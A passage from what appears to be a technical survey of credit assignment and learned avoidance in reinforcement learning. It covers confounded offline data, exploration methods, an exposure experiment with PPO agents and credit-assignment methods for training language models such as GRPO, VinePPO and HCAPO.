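Causal-DQN did less well relative to a second, generally stronger demonstrator, with an average of 0.55. In Boxing, it scored −17 against the demonstrator's 100, because this demonstrator fought in the half of the ring that the learner couldn't see. When the researchers hid the other half instead, Causal-DQN reached 100. It also did badly in Asterix, where the demonstrator often had several equally good actions to choose from. Li and colleagues note that their bound so far covers only one-step updates. Combining it with the multi-step returns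 and eligibility traces that help with delayed rewards would need further work.

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) relies less on the log. It uses a causal Bellman equation to turn confounded data into a shaping reward for tasks with continuous actions, and the learner then gathers its own experience. If the shaping takes the potential-based form described earlier, a misleading log can slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

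### Learning a model and moving it to new conditions

A learner can also use the log to build a model of the environment and plan with it. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) developed a proxy method for this in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*. Their hidden variable is a lasting feature of the situation, such as a patient's frailty, and the previous and current observations serve as its two proxies. The method needs the hidden variable to persist, because if it changed at random at every step, earlier observations would contain no information about it.

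A test of the method used a simulated clinic with four levels of illness, three treatments and a hidden risk level that was either low or high. The resulting policy earned about 1.4% more reward than one based on an uncorrected model, as estimated from 1,000 episodes. The corrected model also predicted the spread of patients' conditions more accurately from the second step onwards.

This is weak support for the method. The gain is small, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. The correction applies only to rewards, while the model of how patients' conditions change still averages over the treatments that doctors actually chose, so it remains confounded. The proof also requires an invertible matrix. In the clinic, illness and risk together have eight possible values, but each observation has only four, so the matrix isn't square and can't be inverted. Proxies need at least as many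 distinct values as what they stand in for, which here would require a longer stretch of history.

Even a perfect correction gives values that hold only for the conditions under which the log was recorded. The adjusted values of −3 and −4 apply to a controller that skips 30% of inspections. The learner now in charge always inspects, so its true returns are 0 and −1. These fall outside the intervals of −7.5 to −2.5 and −6.5 to −1.5, which were correct for the old conditions.

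*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) addresses this problem by combining datasets. In the simplest version of the idea, one dataset shows how outcomes depend on the action and some further variable, and another shows how common each value of that variable is in the new setting. For the rooms, the old log gives the average return for each room with and without an inspection, and the learner's recent record shows that it inspects every time. Together they give average returns of 0 for A and −1 for B. Adjusting for lateness can't produce these values because it doesn't separate returns that follow an inspection from those that don't.

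When hidden causes also affect the data, Liao and colleagues add instruments and proxies. They use an existing algorithm to check whether the available datasets are enough to determine the answer, and it reports failure if they are not. If they are, the method estimates the necessary bridge functions, keeps every version that fits the data reasonably well, and chooses the policy with the best worst case across those versions. For single decisions and simple linear models, the expected loss compared with the best policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the amount of data. The worst case covers only sampling error and gaps in the data, so it does not protect against an invalid instrument or proxy.

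### What only an experiment can settle

Suppose the log records only the room and the return. In the true explanation, lateness leads the controller both to skip the inspection and to choose A. In another, the rooms themselves cause the penalty at random, in 50% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B. Both explanations predict the same frequencies of rooms and returns, so no algorithm can tell them apart from this log, however large it is. Yet A is better by 1 under the first explanation, and B is better by 3 under the second.

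The methods in this section avoid the problem by adding information. Each addition depends on a causal assumption, such as that lateness is the only link or that two sensors make unrelated errors. When nobody can defend such an assumption, the learner needs data in which something unrelated to the hidden cause determines which room the controller visits, as in a forced visit. If the controller kept its old inspection habits, about 25 randomly assigned visits to A would separate an average of −3 from one of −5 by two standard errors.

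The log can still help in planning such an experiment. Bareinboim and colleagues treat this as a separate task, in which a learner first learns what it can from confounded data and then improves its estimates by acting. The learner does not need to test an action if the upper bound on its return is below the lower bound on another action's return. The ranges of possible returns usually overlap, so ruling out an action this way generally also requires some limit on the hidden cause.

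## Bringing the learner back to a state it wrongly avoids

Better credit assignment prevents new errors, but it doesn't undo avoidance that a learner has already acquired. In the two-room example, the learner now always inspects, but its estimate for A is still −5. If nobody recorded the inspections, refitting the old log can't help, and the learner needs new evidence. It can get that evidence by visiting A or by finding out what would have happened there.

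### Random exploration

The simplest source of visits is chance. An *ε-greedy* learner picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. Suppose the learner uses a step size of 0.2 and chooses its room at random in 5% of episodes. Every visit to A now returns 0, so after $n$ visits the estimate is

$$V_n(\text{A}) = -5 \times 0.8^n.$$

A's estimated value is −1.05 after seven visits and −0.84 after eight, so A overtakes B, at −1, on the eighth visit. Half of the random choices lead to A, which gives one visit every 40 episodes on average, so eight visits take about 320 episodes. A learner that weights all past returns equally would need the 201 visits calculated earlier, or about 8,000 episodes.

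The learner should randomise only its choice of room. If it also randomised 5% of its inspection decisions, it would skip one inspection in 40, and a visit to A after a skipped inspection returns −10. One such return just after the eighth harmless visit would lower the estimate for A to −2.7, making B the higher-valued room again.

The learner is also unlikely to reach an avoided state by chance if that state is several decisions away. If reaching A took five unusual choices in a row, each with a probability of 2.5%, the learner would get there about once in 100 million episodes.

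In theory, a learner with a fixed ε keeps trying every action in the states it visits, so it eventually gets the evidence it needs, but this can take very long. Theorists measure the resulting loss as *regret*, the expected reward missed compared with always choosing the option that is best at the time. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) prove in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* that for any ε, a single change in the rewards can cause an ε-greedy learner a regret of at least 1/8 per round, with rewards between 0 and 1. In their example, one option always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 at first and 1 after the change. The learner averages all the rewards it has seen from each option, so the second option's average reaches 0.5 only once the learner has sampled it as many times after the change as before. A higher ε doesn't solve this, because the learner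 then also collects more zeros before the change.

Some learners don't need to explore. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) identifies exactly when a learner that never explores can get stuck. It can get stuck on a "decoy", an inferior option that would be the best under some other set of rewards in which the decoy's own reward is unchanged. Room B is a decoy because it returns −1 whether A returns 0 or −5. If the learner knew that A always returns 1 more than B, it could work out A's value from B's and would switch without testing A.

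### Optimism and confidence bounds

A designer who suspects that A is safe can overwrite the learner's estimate of A with 0, the highest possible return. The learner then goes to A in the next episode and keeps going there if it is safe. If A still returned −5, the estimate would fall to −1 after one visit and −1.8 after two, so the experiment would reduce the total return by at most 8 points.

An *upper confidence bound* (UCB) learner builds this optimism into every choice. It picks the option with the largest value of

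$$\bar x_i + R\sqrt{\frac{\xi \ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the option's average return so far, $n_i$ the number of times the learner has tried it, $t$ the total number of episodes, $R$ the range of possible returns and $\xi$ a constant. The second term grows slowly for an option the learner neglects, so the learner always comes back in the end.

How soon the learner returns to A depends heavily on $\xi$. In the two-room example, $R$ is 11, and A starts with fifty visits and an average of −5. The learner returns about 500 episodes after taking over if $\xi = 2$, but only after about 700,000 if $\xi = 1/2$.

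Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, show that long waits are the price of efficiency. Let $\mathbb{E}[R_T]$ be a policy's expected regret over $T$ rounds when the rewards never change, and $\mathbb{E}^*[R_T]$ its regret when a poor option becomes the best one for a while, at a random time. Then, for policies that try the poor option neither almost never nor very often,

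$$\mathbb{E}^*[R_T] \ge C\,\frac{T}{\mathbb{E}[R_T]},$$

where $C$ depends on the rewards. Standard UCB has a regret of only about $\log T$ in a stable world, so it must lose at least on the order of $T/\log T$ when a neglected option improves.

They make the learner forget old rewards, either by gradually giving them less weight or by using only the last $\tau$ rounds. With a window of 100 episodes, the learner would have no record of A after 100 episodes in B and would have to try it again. If the number of changes is known and limited, a well-chosen window keeps the regret near $\sqrt{T \log T}$. However, this bound assumes that the differences between options stay fixed as $T$ grows. Mendelson and Tadmor allow small differences that depend on $T$, and prove that every window length can then lead to regret of at least order $T^{2/3}$, even with at most one change. A window short enough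 to exclude misleading data can also discard useful data. Another known method achieves regret of roughly $T^{1/2}$ on the same problems.

### Novelty bonuses

Many deep learners add a reward for novelty. Most such bonuses shrink with every visit and never increase. If the bonus after $n$ visits is $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, A's bonus after 50 visits stays at $\beta/\sqrt{50}$ while the learner is away. This bonus has to make up a difference of 4 between the rooms, so the learner never returns if $\beta$ is below 28.

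*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) contrasts these bonuses with the one in Dyna-Q+, an agent Richard Sutton described in 1990. The Dyna-Q+ bonus grows with the time since the learner last visited a state. Suppose the bonus is $0.2\sqrt{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the number of episodes since the learner last entered the room. The learner returns to A after 400 episodes, again after another 225, and then at ever shorter intervals as its estimate of A improves. That estimate overtakes the one for B after about 850 episodes. A bonus like this suits a changing environment, but it also keeps sending the learner back to states that really are bad.

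*Never Give Up* (2020) resets part of its bonus every episode, so a state the learner has visited thousands of times can count as new again. This wouldn't help in the two-room example, because the learner enters only one room per episode and either room is new at that point.

A bonus can even steer an agent away from the test it needs. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) imagine a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent can run a test that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but running it switches off a display of random digits and colours. They prove that an agent maximising a count-based bonus over 64 steps or more always skips the test, and so does one rewarded for observations that are hard to predict. This is because the display keeps producing bonuses even though the agent can learn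 nothing from it.

Rewarding the agent for the total information it gains about which possible world is real avoids this problem, as long as there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. Viteri and colleagues analyse the best policy for each bonus, so their results don't show what a trained agent would learn.

### Forced visits on a schedule

A schedule makes the visits predictable. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) combines an ordinary learner with forced tests of every option at regular intervals. If the tests take up 5% of episodes, the two-room learner tests each room once every 40 episodes. Random exploration would visit A at the same average rate, but could by chance leave a long gap between visits.

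The returns from the forced visits go to a change detector, not to the ordinary learner. When the detector finds that any option's returns have changed, the procedure discards all old data and starts again. If A's returns had not changed, seven zeros in a row would have a probability below 1%. A detector with a 1% threshold would therefore react after about 280 episodes, and the restart would erase the −5.

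Huang and colleagues prove that with $K$ options and $N$ changes the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KNT\log T}$, and that no method can do better than $\sqrt{KNT}$ in the worst case. The upper bound requires the changes to be far enough apart for the detector to catch each one.

Forced visits at a constant rate keep reducing reward when nothing changes, and the best rate depends on how many changes to expect. *Diminishing Exploration* (2024) instead tests less and less often until the detector finds a change. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) applies this to options whose condition can change while they aren't being used, with gaps between tests that grow roughly as the square root of the time since the last detected change. The designer doesn't need to know the number of changes in advance, but if a state becomes safe after a long period without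 detected changes, the learner takes longer to test it again.

### Evidence without a visit

A learner can correct its estimate for a room without going there if it receives feedback on what that room would have returned. If a simulator reported A's return after every episode in B, the estimate for A would overtake B's after eight episodes. Because this feedback doesn't depend on the learner's choices, it corrects underestimates as readily as overestimates, and simple averages converge to the true values if the environment is stable. Full feedback also helped the beekeepers in Rich and Gureckis's experiment, though they still made mistakes. But the feedback must be accurate. A simulator fitted to the old log without the inspection record would keep reporting an average of −5 for A.

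Other agents can also supply the missing data. Eight visits to A by another controller that always inspects would be enough. But agents that learn from each other can come to avoid the same things. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) studies agents that see the full history of earlier choices and results and then pick what looks best for themselves. If the best option fails on its first trial while another succeeds, the agents may never try the best one again. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) says that some chance of such a failure is typical when the options are unrelated. Denrell points to a similar bias in online reviews, a form of the hot stove effect. People avoid badly reviewed products, so bad reviews last longer than good ones. More agents therefore help only if some of them have a reason to visit the avoided state.

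### An exposure experiment with trained agents

*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, July 2026) tested whether learned avoidance ends when its cause does. Prasad trained PPO agents in small grid worlds and changed one part of the reward at a time to produce behaviour resembling a psychological disorder.

In the anxiety task, a valuable goal lay at the end of a corridor lined with lava, and a goal worth 15% as much lay equally far away along an open path. The agent received a penalty whenever lava was in view. In the trauma task, a tile on the short route to the goal gave a shock, and the agent could avoid the tile by taking a long detour. Prasad chose in advance to measure mainly how often the agent took the risky goal and how far it stayed from the shock tile.

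Ordinary PPO agents chose the risky goal 73% of the time, while agents with the strongest penalty never did. Agents in three other controls, which had random inputs to the value network, a novelty bonus, or the study's extra inputs about the agent's situation without the penalty, chose it between 53% and 100% of the time. Each condition had ten runs, except the anxiety penalty, which had thirty. Penalties of the same size that did not depend on the lava in view produced little or no avoidance.

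Prasad then continued training the most avoidant agents and measured how often they took the feared route:

| Further training | Anxiety task | Trauma task |
|---|---|---|
| Original penalty kept | 0.00 (5 runs) | 0.00 (5 runs) |
| Original penalty removed | 0.20 (5 runs) | 0.20 (5 runs) |
| Graded penalty on the avoidance route | 0.93 (15 runs) | 0.90 (10 runs) |

The confidence intervals suggest that each run either recovered completely or not at all. For both anxiety and trauma, they match recovery in one of five runs after simple removal. After the graded penalty, they match recovery in 14 of 15 runs for anxiety and 9 of 10 for trauma. If these counts are right, chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 experiments for anxiety and once in 60 for trauma. The evidence that the graded penalty works is therefore fairly good, despite the small number of runs.

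Agents that had instead learned from a distorted reward to approach lava, keep returning to a checkpoint or stay on a "drug" tile stopped without help once the reward returned to normal. They were still visiting those places, so they could learn that the reward had changed.

### Why rewarding arrival failed

The graded penalty made the safe route less attractive and then faded to zero during training. Prasad tested the agents afterwards without it, so the recovery didn't depend on a continuing incentive. The idea follows the clinical technique of exposure with response prevention. An earlier attempt had offered a reward for reaching the avoided route, but the avoidant agents never went there, so the reward never affected their training.

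In the two-room example, too, a bonus of 10 for entering A has no effect on a learner that never enters A, but the learner already enters B, so a penalty of 5 for entering B applies on every visit. With a step size of 0.2, B's estimate falls from −1 to −5.2 in eight episodes. The learner then tries A, gets a return of 0, and keeps choosing A.

This method can also backfire, because once the learner leaves B, its estimate for B stays at −5.2 even after the penalty ends. That does no harm if A is safe, but if A still returned −5, the learner would stay in A and lose 4 points in every episode. To prevent this, the designer can restore B's old estimate when the penalty ends or make sure the learner keeps visiting both rooms while the penalty fades.

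Prasad's experiment demonstrates that avoidance can persist after a penalty ends, not that agents misattribute penalties. The agents received a penalty for seeing lava or stepping on the shock tile, so they were right to avoid both until it ended. The study compared the graded penalty only with keeping or removing the original one, so it doesn't show whether scheduled visits or more random exploration would have worked as well.

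Another test used three-dimensional scenes and raw pixels, but it could not provide evidence about anxiety. The agents took the safe route every time even without a penalty, so a penalty could not make them more avoidant.

### The case for caution

All methods that send the learner back assume that it can survive a bad visit. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, point out that random exploration does not guarantee survival. In one of their test environments, a robot must cross an island without touching the water, even while it is still learning, because water would break it. Novelty bonuses can be worse. In one of Prasad's lava tasks, agents with such a bonus succeeded in only 6% of episodes because they kept exploring the lava, while ordinary PPO agents always succeeded.

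Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) formalize this concern in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study agents that are certain to become optimal eventually in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. They prove that, unless near-perfect reward forever is possible, it will with probability 1 either destroy itself or lose the ability to destroy itself, which they count as incapacitation. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the issue by assuming that an agent can always get from any state to any other.

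One proposal is to leave exploration to a mentor. The agent hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. However, a mentor who also avoids room A would never provide the missing evidence.

The theorem is a strong argument against open-ended exploration but a weaker one against a limited test, because an agent can visit a known room eight times without exploring everything forever.

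Pessimistic offline learning gives another argument for caution. A learner with only a fixed log can choose the option with the highest *lower* confidence bound, so that a few lucky samples don't mislead it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that such a learner can compete with any policy the log covers well, even if the log covers other policies badly. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that for a class of problems with linear structure, pessimism comes close to the best result any method could guarantee from the same data.

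*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) shows that when the log contains a fixed number of samples of each option, neutral and even optimistic rules come within a logarithmic factor of the best worst-case result, as pessimistic rules do. This worst-case criterion therefore gives no particular reason to prefer pessimism.

More importantly for avoidance, these guarantees are for learners that cannot collect more data. In the two-room log, lower bounds set two standard errors below the averages are −6.4 for A and −2.8 for B. As the learner keeps visiting B, B's bound rises towards −1, while A's stays the same. Pessimism then strengthens the avoidance, as the worst-case bounds for hidden causes do. It is therefore a poor way to decide which data to collect next, though it is a reasonable way to choose a policy from a log.

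### When a test visit is worth its risk

The earlier rule for testing A assumed that one visit would settle the matter and that a bad visit would do no lasting harm. A more general rule is to run the test if

$$p\,g\,N > (1-p)\,(mL + hDN).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the state is now safe, $g$ is the gain per episode if it is, and $N$ is the number of episodes left. The right-hand side covers the case in which the state is still bad. The test then takes $m$ visits on average, each with a loss of $L$, and has a probability $h$ of doing permanent harm, with a loss of $D$ in every remaining episode.

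Suppose that $p$ is 10% and that A, if still bad, returns 0 or −10 equally often, so that an average visit returns 4 less than going to B. If visits do no permanent harm, a test of eight visits is worthwhile when more than 288 episodes remain. If the learner stops at the first −10, it detects a bad room after about two visits on average, and the threshold falls to 72 episodes. A bad room would return 0 on all eight visits in only about one of every 256 tests.

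The designer can also recalculate $p$ after every visit, as the fox in Meacham and Bergstrom's model does after every burrow. Each return of 0 doubles the odds that A is safe, so three in a row raise $p$ from 10% to 47%. The designer should base the starting value of $p$ on what has changed, such as the learner's new habit of inspecting, because the old estimate contains no information about that.

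The loss from permanent harm also grows with $N$, so even with unlimited time left, the test is worthwhile only if $p\,g > (1-p)\,hD$. With $p = 0.1$, $g = 1$ and $D = 100$, the chance $h$ of permanent harm over the whole test has to be below about 1 in 900. A designer who can't meet that limit with a direct visit may still be able to test the state in a simulator, send a human operator, or add a separate fail-safe policy that takes over before the learner reaches the danger.

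## Assigning credit when training language models

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning, often with a single reward at the end of a long answer or task. Much recent research aims to identify which parts of the answer led to that reward. Assigning credit to smaller parts can speed up learning a good deal, but it can't correct a reward given for the wrong thing, and it provides no evidence about approaches the model never tries.

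### One mark for thousands of tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is zero until the answer is complete. A checker then gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. As *RREDCoT* points out, the reasoning before the answer receives no direct reward. It matters only because it changes the probability that the model answers correctly.

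The delay is therefore as long as the answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* gives typical lengths of about 500 tokens for school mathematics and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. *Agents*, models that act over many turns by calling tools or browsing websites, often go through 100,000 tokens or more before they receive a reward.

The most popular training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes no attempt to divide the mark. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and gives every token in answer $i$ the same advantage:

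$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so every token of a right answer gets +1.73 and every token of a wrong one gets −0.58. A wrong answer may contain twenty correct steps and one arithmetic error, and the tokens in all 21 steps get −0.58.

Penalties for good steps are mostly noise, which averages out over many groups but slows learning. If $n$ of the eight answers contain a step and a share $p$ of those are right, the step's advantages add up to $n(p-0.25)/0.433$. This total is positive whenever answers with the step are right more often than the group as a whole. For example, a useful step that appears in the two right answers and two of the wrong ones gets +2.31 in total. If all eight answers get the same mark, every advantage is zero and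 the model learns nothing from the group.

### Sampling what follows from each step

PPO, the standard algorithm before GRPO, trains a second network to estimate the value of each partial answer. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) compared such a network's estimates with reference values, each averaged over 256 sampled continuations. For most of training, the network picked the best of five possible next steps hardly more often than chance. Its predictions still explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, so the usual check on such networks had shown nothing wrong. A network can probably achieve that by recognising which problems are hard, without being able to tell a good next step from a bad one.

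VinePPO does without the network. It feeds a partial answer back to the model, samples $K$ continuations and averages their marks:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the $k$-th continuation. The advantage of a reasoning step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. With the default of nine continuations and a true success rate of 50%, each estimate has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. The estimates are rough but unbiased.

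Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. VinePPO scored higher than PPO, GRPO and three other methods. Because of the extra sampling, each training iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's with the smaller model and up to twice as long with the larger one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO took with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger, even though the researchers had tuned the settings for PPO. They also found that most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success.

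Restarting from the middle is easy with text but harder for agents, because the website or file system must also be restored to its earlier state. *From Reasoning to Agentic* gives a small example in which the recorded text, actions and results don't show whether an action was helpful or harmful, the same problem as in the two-room log.

Tree methods can get a similar estimate without extra samples. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, introduced TEMPO, which arranges the group's answers in a tree that branches wherever two answers diverge. The value $V$ of an opening is the average mark of all answers that share it, and each token gets

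$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the eight answers in the example share a first sentence and then split evenly between two approaches, and both right answers use the first. The value rises from 0.25 to 0.5 at the token where the first approach begins. A wrong answer that uses this approach gets $(-0.25+0.25)/0.433 = 0$ for that token, so it isn't penalized for the good choice.

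This protection ends once an answer's text diverges from the others. If a wrong answer differs from the other three at the next token, its value drops from 0.5 to 0 and that token gets −1.73, even if the difference is only a choice between two synonyms and the model made the real mistake a page later.

Tran and colleagues tested TEMPO on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark to 87.0% and 91.0%, compared with 82.4% and 87.6% for GRPO, in roughly the same training time. Some related methods choose where to branch, for example at tokens where the model's predictions are uncertain.

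Developers can also train a *process reward model* to score each step. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that this requires costly human labels and that the scores can be unreliable on unfamiliar tasks. Some developers generate the labels from sampled continuations instead. *From Reasoning to Agentic* treats the model's scores as predictions that need to be checked against real continuations or interventions before they are interpreted as causal credit.

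### Hindsight from attempts already made

Several methods for agents build on GiGPO, a 2025 algorithm that compares steps taken from the same observation, such as a web page, in different attempts. HCAPO, introduced by Tan and colleagues in March 2026, uses hindsight instead. It shows the model the successful outcome and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. This requires only a scoring pass over existing text, which takes 8.3% of training time.

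The original hindsight method divides this probability by the one the policy gave the action at the time. HCAPO divides by the average hindsight probability of all $T$ actions in the attempt:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_k)}.$$

It limits extreme ratios, multiplies each by the discounted return, standardises the results and adds them to GRPO's advantage.

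The substitution can reverse the credit. For example, an attempt might have nine routine actions, each with a probability of 0.95 with or without hindsight, and one decisive action that hindsight raises from 0.2 to 0.6. The original ratios are 1 for the routine actions and 3 for the decisive one. HCAPO's are 1.04 and 0.66, so the decisive action gets the least credit. A safeguard that removes negative hindsight credit from successful attempts limits the harm. In a failed attempt with a return of 0, the hindsight value is zero at every step, so the method can't identify useful steps.

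HCAPO nevertheless outperformed GRPO in tests. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it succeeded on 91.4% of tasks in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it succeeded on 73.8%, compared with 66.1%. Its margins over GiGPO were only 0.6 and 1.0 points, well within the variation between runs.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid estimating the hindsight probability at all. If each action leads to a single known next state and the only reward is a pass at the end, Bayes' rule reduces the hindsight ratio to

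$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability of eventual success and $s'$ is the next state. An action that doubles the chance of success has a ratio of 2. GraphHCA takes the logarithm as the step's credit and estimates $\Phi$ by merging identical states from all attempts into one graph. Good steps in a failed attempt can then earn credit if other attempts succeeded from the same place.

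The merging requires that the chance of success depend only on the current state. Suppose an agent passes whenever it has inspected the machine, regardless of its room, with the same frequencies as in the two-room log. If the description of the room doesn't mention the inspection, the graph gives success rates of 70% before the choice, 50% in A and 90% in B. Ignoring a small discount, A gets credit of $\log(0.5/0.7) = -0.34$ and B gets +0.25, even though the room has no effect. VinePPO would give both rooms zero credit because it continues from the full transcript, where the inspection has already determined the result.

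Gains on the benchmarks were large despite the assumption. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ALFWorld success rose from 71.1% under GRPO to 95.7%, and with a 7-billion-parameter model it rose from 73.4% to 96.9%. The graph calculations took 0.062% of each iteration. When Zhu and colleagues valued each state by its best continuation instead of its average one, the smaller model's success fell to 90.1%, so it helps to consider how often a route fails as well as whether it can succeed.

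### Adjusting the credit from group to step

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes GRPO's credit for the whole attempt, $A^{\mathrm{E}}$, with GiGPO's credit for the step, $A^{\mathrm{S}}$. Its method, GACA, relies more on step credit when the model's response was surprising:

$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda_t)A_t^{\mathrm{E}} + \lambda_t A_t^{\mathrm{S}}, \qquad \lambda_t = \min\{0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1\}.$$

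Here $c_t$ is the response's average surprise per token, divided by the average for the attempt. The rationale is that when the model is uncertain, it has several plausible actions, and step credit can distinguish between them. But surprising wording can also raise $c_t$ when the action was never in doubt.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GACA reached 96.9% on ALFWorld. The best fixed mixture reached 93.1%, and shuffling the surprise scores within each attempt gave 88.5%. These comparisons use the same credit estimates throughout, so they are more informative than the comparison with published scores, but the ALFWorld results come from a single trained model of each size. GACA's calculation adds 0.09 seconds to an iteration of about 372 seconds.

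*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., October 2026) assigns credit in attempts too long to fit in the model's context. When the context fills up, the model writes a summary that cites earlier turns as important. The training algorithm compares these citations across the group of attempts. A cited turn in a successful attempt gets extra credit unless a failed attempt cites a similar turn. The extra credit is larger if at least two successful attempts cite a similar turn. Turns cited at least twice, and only in failed attempts, can get a larger penalty.

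On BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent searches a fixed collection of documents, Self-Credit reached 40.6% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 47.0% with a 32-billion-parameter one. The best alternatives reached 32.1% and 41.4%. The test has only 83 questions, so these margins are about seven and five questions. Without the extra penalty for repeated failures, accuracy fell to 26.5% and 34.9%, and the smaller model searched excessively and failed to commit to an answer.

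*RREDCoT* adapts RUDDER's idea of paying for changes in a forecast, with the language model itself as the forecaster. It splits the reasoning into segments and computes two probabilities after each one. $R_t$ is the probability of the correct answer if the model stopped there, and $\hat v_t$ is the probability that it would go on to write a known reference solution. Before rescaling, a segment's share of the reward is

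$$\sigma_t = R_{t+1} - R_t + \hat v_{t+1} - \hat v_t.$$

The model only has to score existing text. But $\hat v$ counts only the reference solutions, so it undervalues reasoning that reaches the right answer another way. The paper assumes such alternatives are rare. Where they are common, the method would steer the model towards the approach in the reference solutions.

### Why the scores don't give a ranking

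The table gives each method's gain as its own paper reports it:

| Method | Where the extra information comes from | Parameters (billions) | Gain over GRPO, in percentage points | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | New continuations from each step | 1.1 and 7 | Ahead on both mathematics sets | Iterations up to 5 and 2 times as long as PPO's |
| TEMPO | Shared openings within the group | 1.7 and 4 | 4.6 and 3.4 (MATH) | Little |
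| HCAPO | The model's view once it knows the outcome | 1.5 and 7 | 14.2 and 13.8 (ALFWorld) | 8.3% of training time |
| GraphHCA | States that several attempts share | 1.5 and 7 | 24.6 and 23.5 (ALFWorld) | 0.062% of an iteration |
| GACA | Surprise at the model's own response | 1.5 | 10.9 over its own whole-attempt control (ALFWorld) | 0.02% of an iteration |
| Self-Credit | Citations compared across the group | 8 and 32 | 12.9 and 13.7 (BrowseComp-Plus) | Writing summaries |

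GRPO's score varies from paper to paper, so the gains over it don't reliably rank the methods. With the 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop, GRPO reaches 66.1% in Tan and colleagues' table, which copies the figure from the GiGPO paper, and 75.4% in Zhu and colleagues' table. HCAPO's 73.8% is 7.7 points above the first figure and 1.6 points below the second. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, GACA's whole-attempt control, which closely resembles GRPO, reached 85.9%, while the other two papers report 72.8% and 71.1% for GRPO. Differences in training and evaluation can therefore matter as much as the credit method.

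The papers also report results from different points in training. GACA trained for 300 updates, tested the smaller model every five updates and reported the best result. After 150 updates, the length of GraphHCA's training, GACA's smaller model scored 92.2%, below GraphHCA's 95.7%. Some WebShop results were measured with a limit of 15 steps and others with a limit of 30. *From Reasoning to Agentic* declines to build a leaderboard from such results.

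Which method scores higher can also depend on the task. GiGPO clearly beats GRPO on ALFWorld, but on GAIA, a set of research questions, Yin and colleagues measured 13.3% for GiGPO and 34.3% for GRPO. The untrained model scored 23.4%, so training with GiGPO's finer credit made the model worse on GAIA.

### Tasks of fifty turns or more

ALFWorld ends an attempt after 50 steps, so success there is weak evidence of success on much longer tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* mentions software agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Under GRPO, one wrong tool call at turn 3 can cause dozens of correct later turns to receive the same penalty. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers and concluded that a single final score becomes less informative as tasks lengthen, in both training and evaluation. They also warn that step-by-step scores for training and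 evaluation may rest on the same mistaken idea of progress, in which case the evaluation would miss the error.

Yin and colleagues provide some direct evidence from long attempts. Self-Credit's agents averaged 38 to 39 turns on BrowseComp-Plus. An alternative called ECHO, which credits selected turns only in successful attempts, averaged 63 turns with the smaller model. It scored 32.1%, the same as a method that averaged 13 turns and gave every turn equal credit, so longer attempts are not better in themselves. Yin and colleagues also cite a 2026 project that trains models on games of more than 100 turns with a learned value network, so GRPO's approach hasn't replaced such networks everywhere.

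### When the mark rewards the wrong thing

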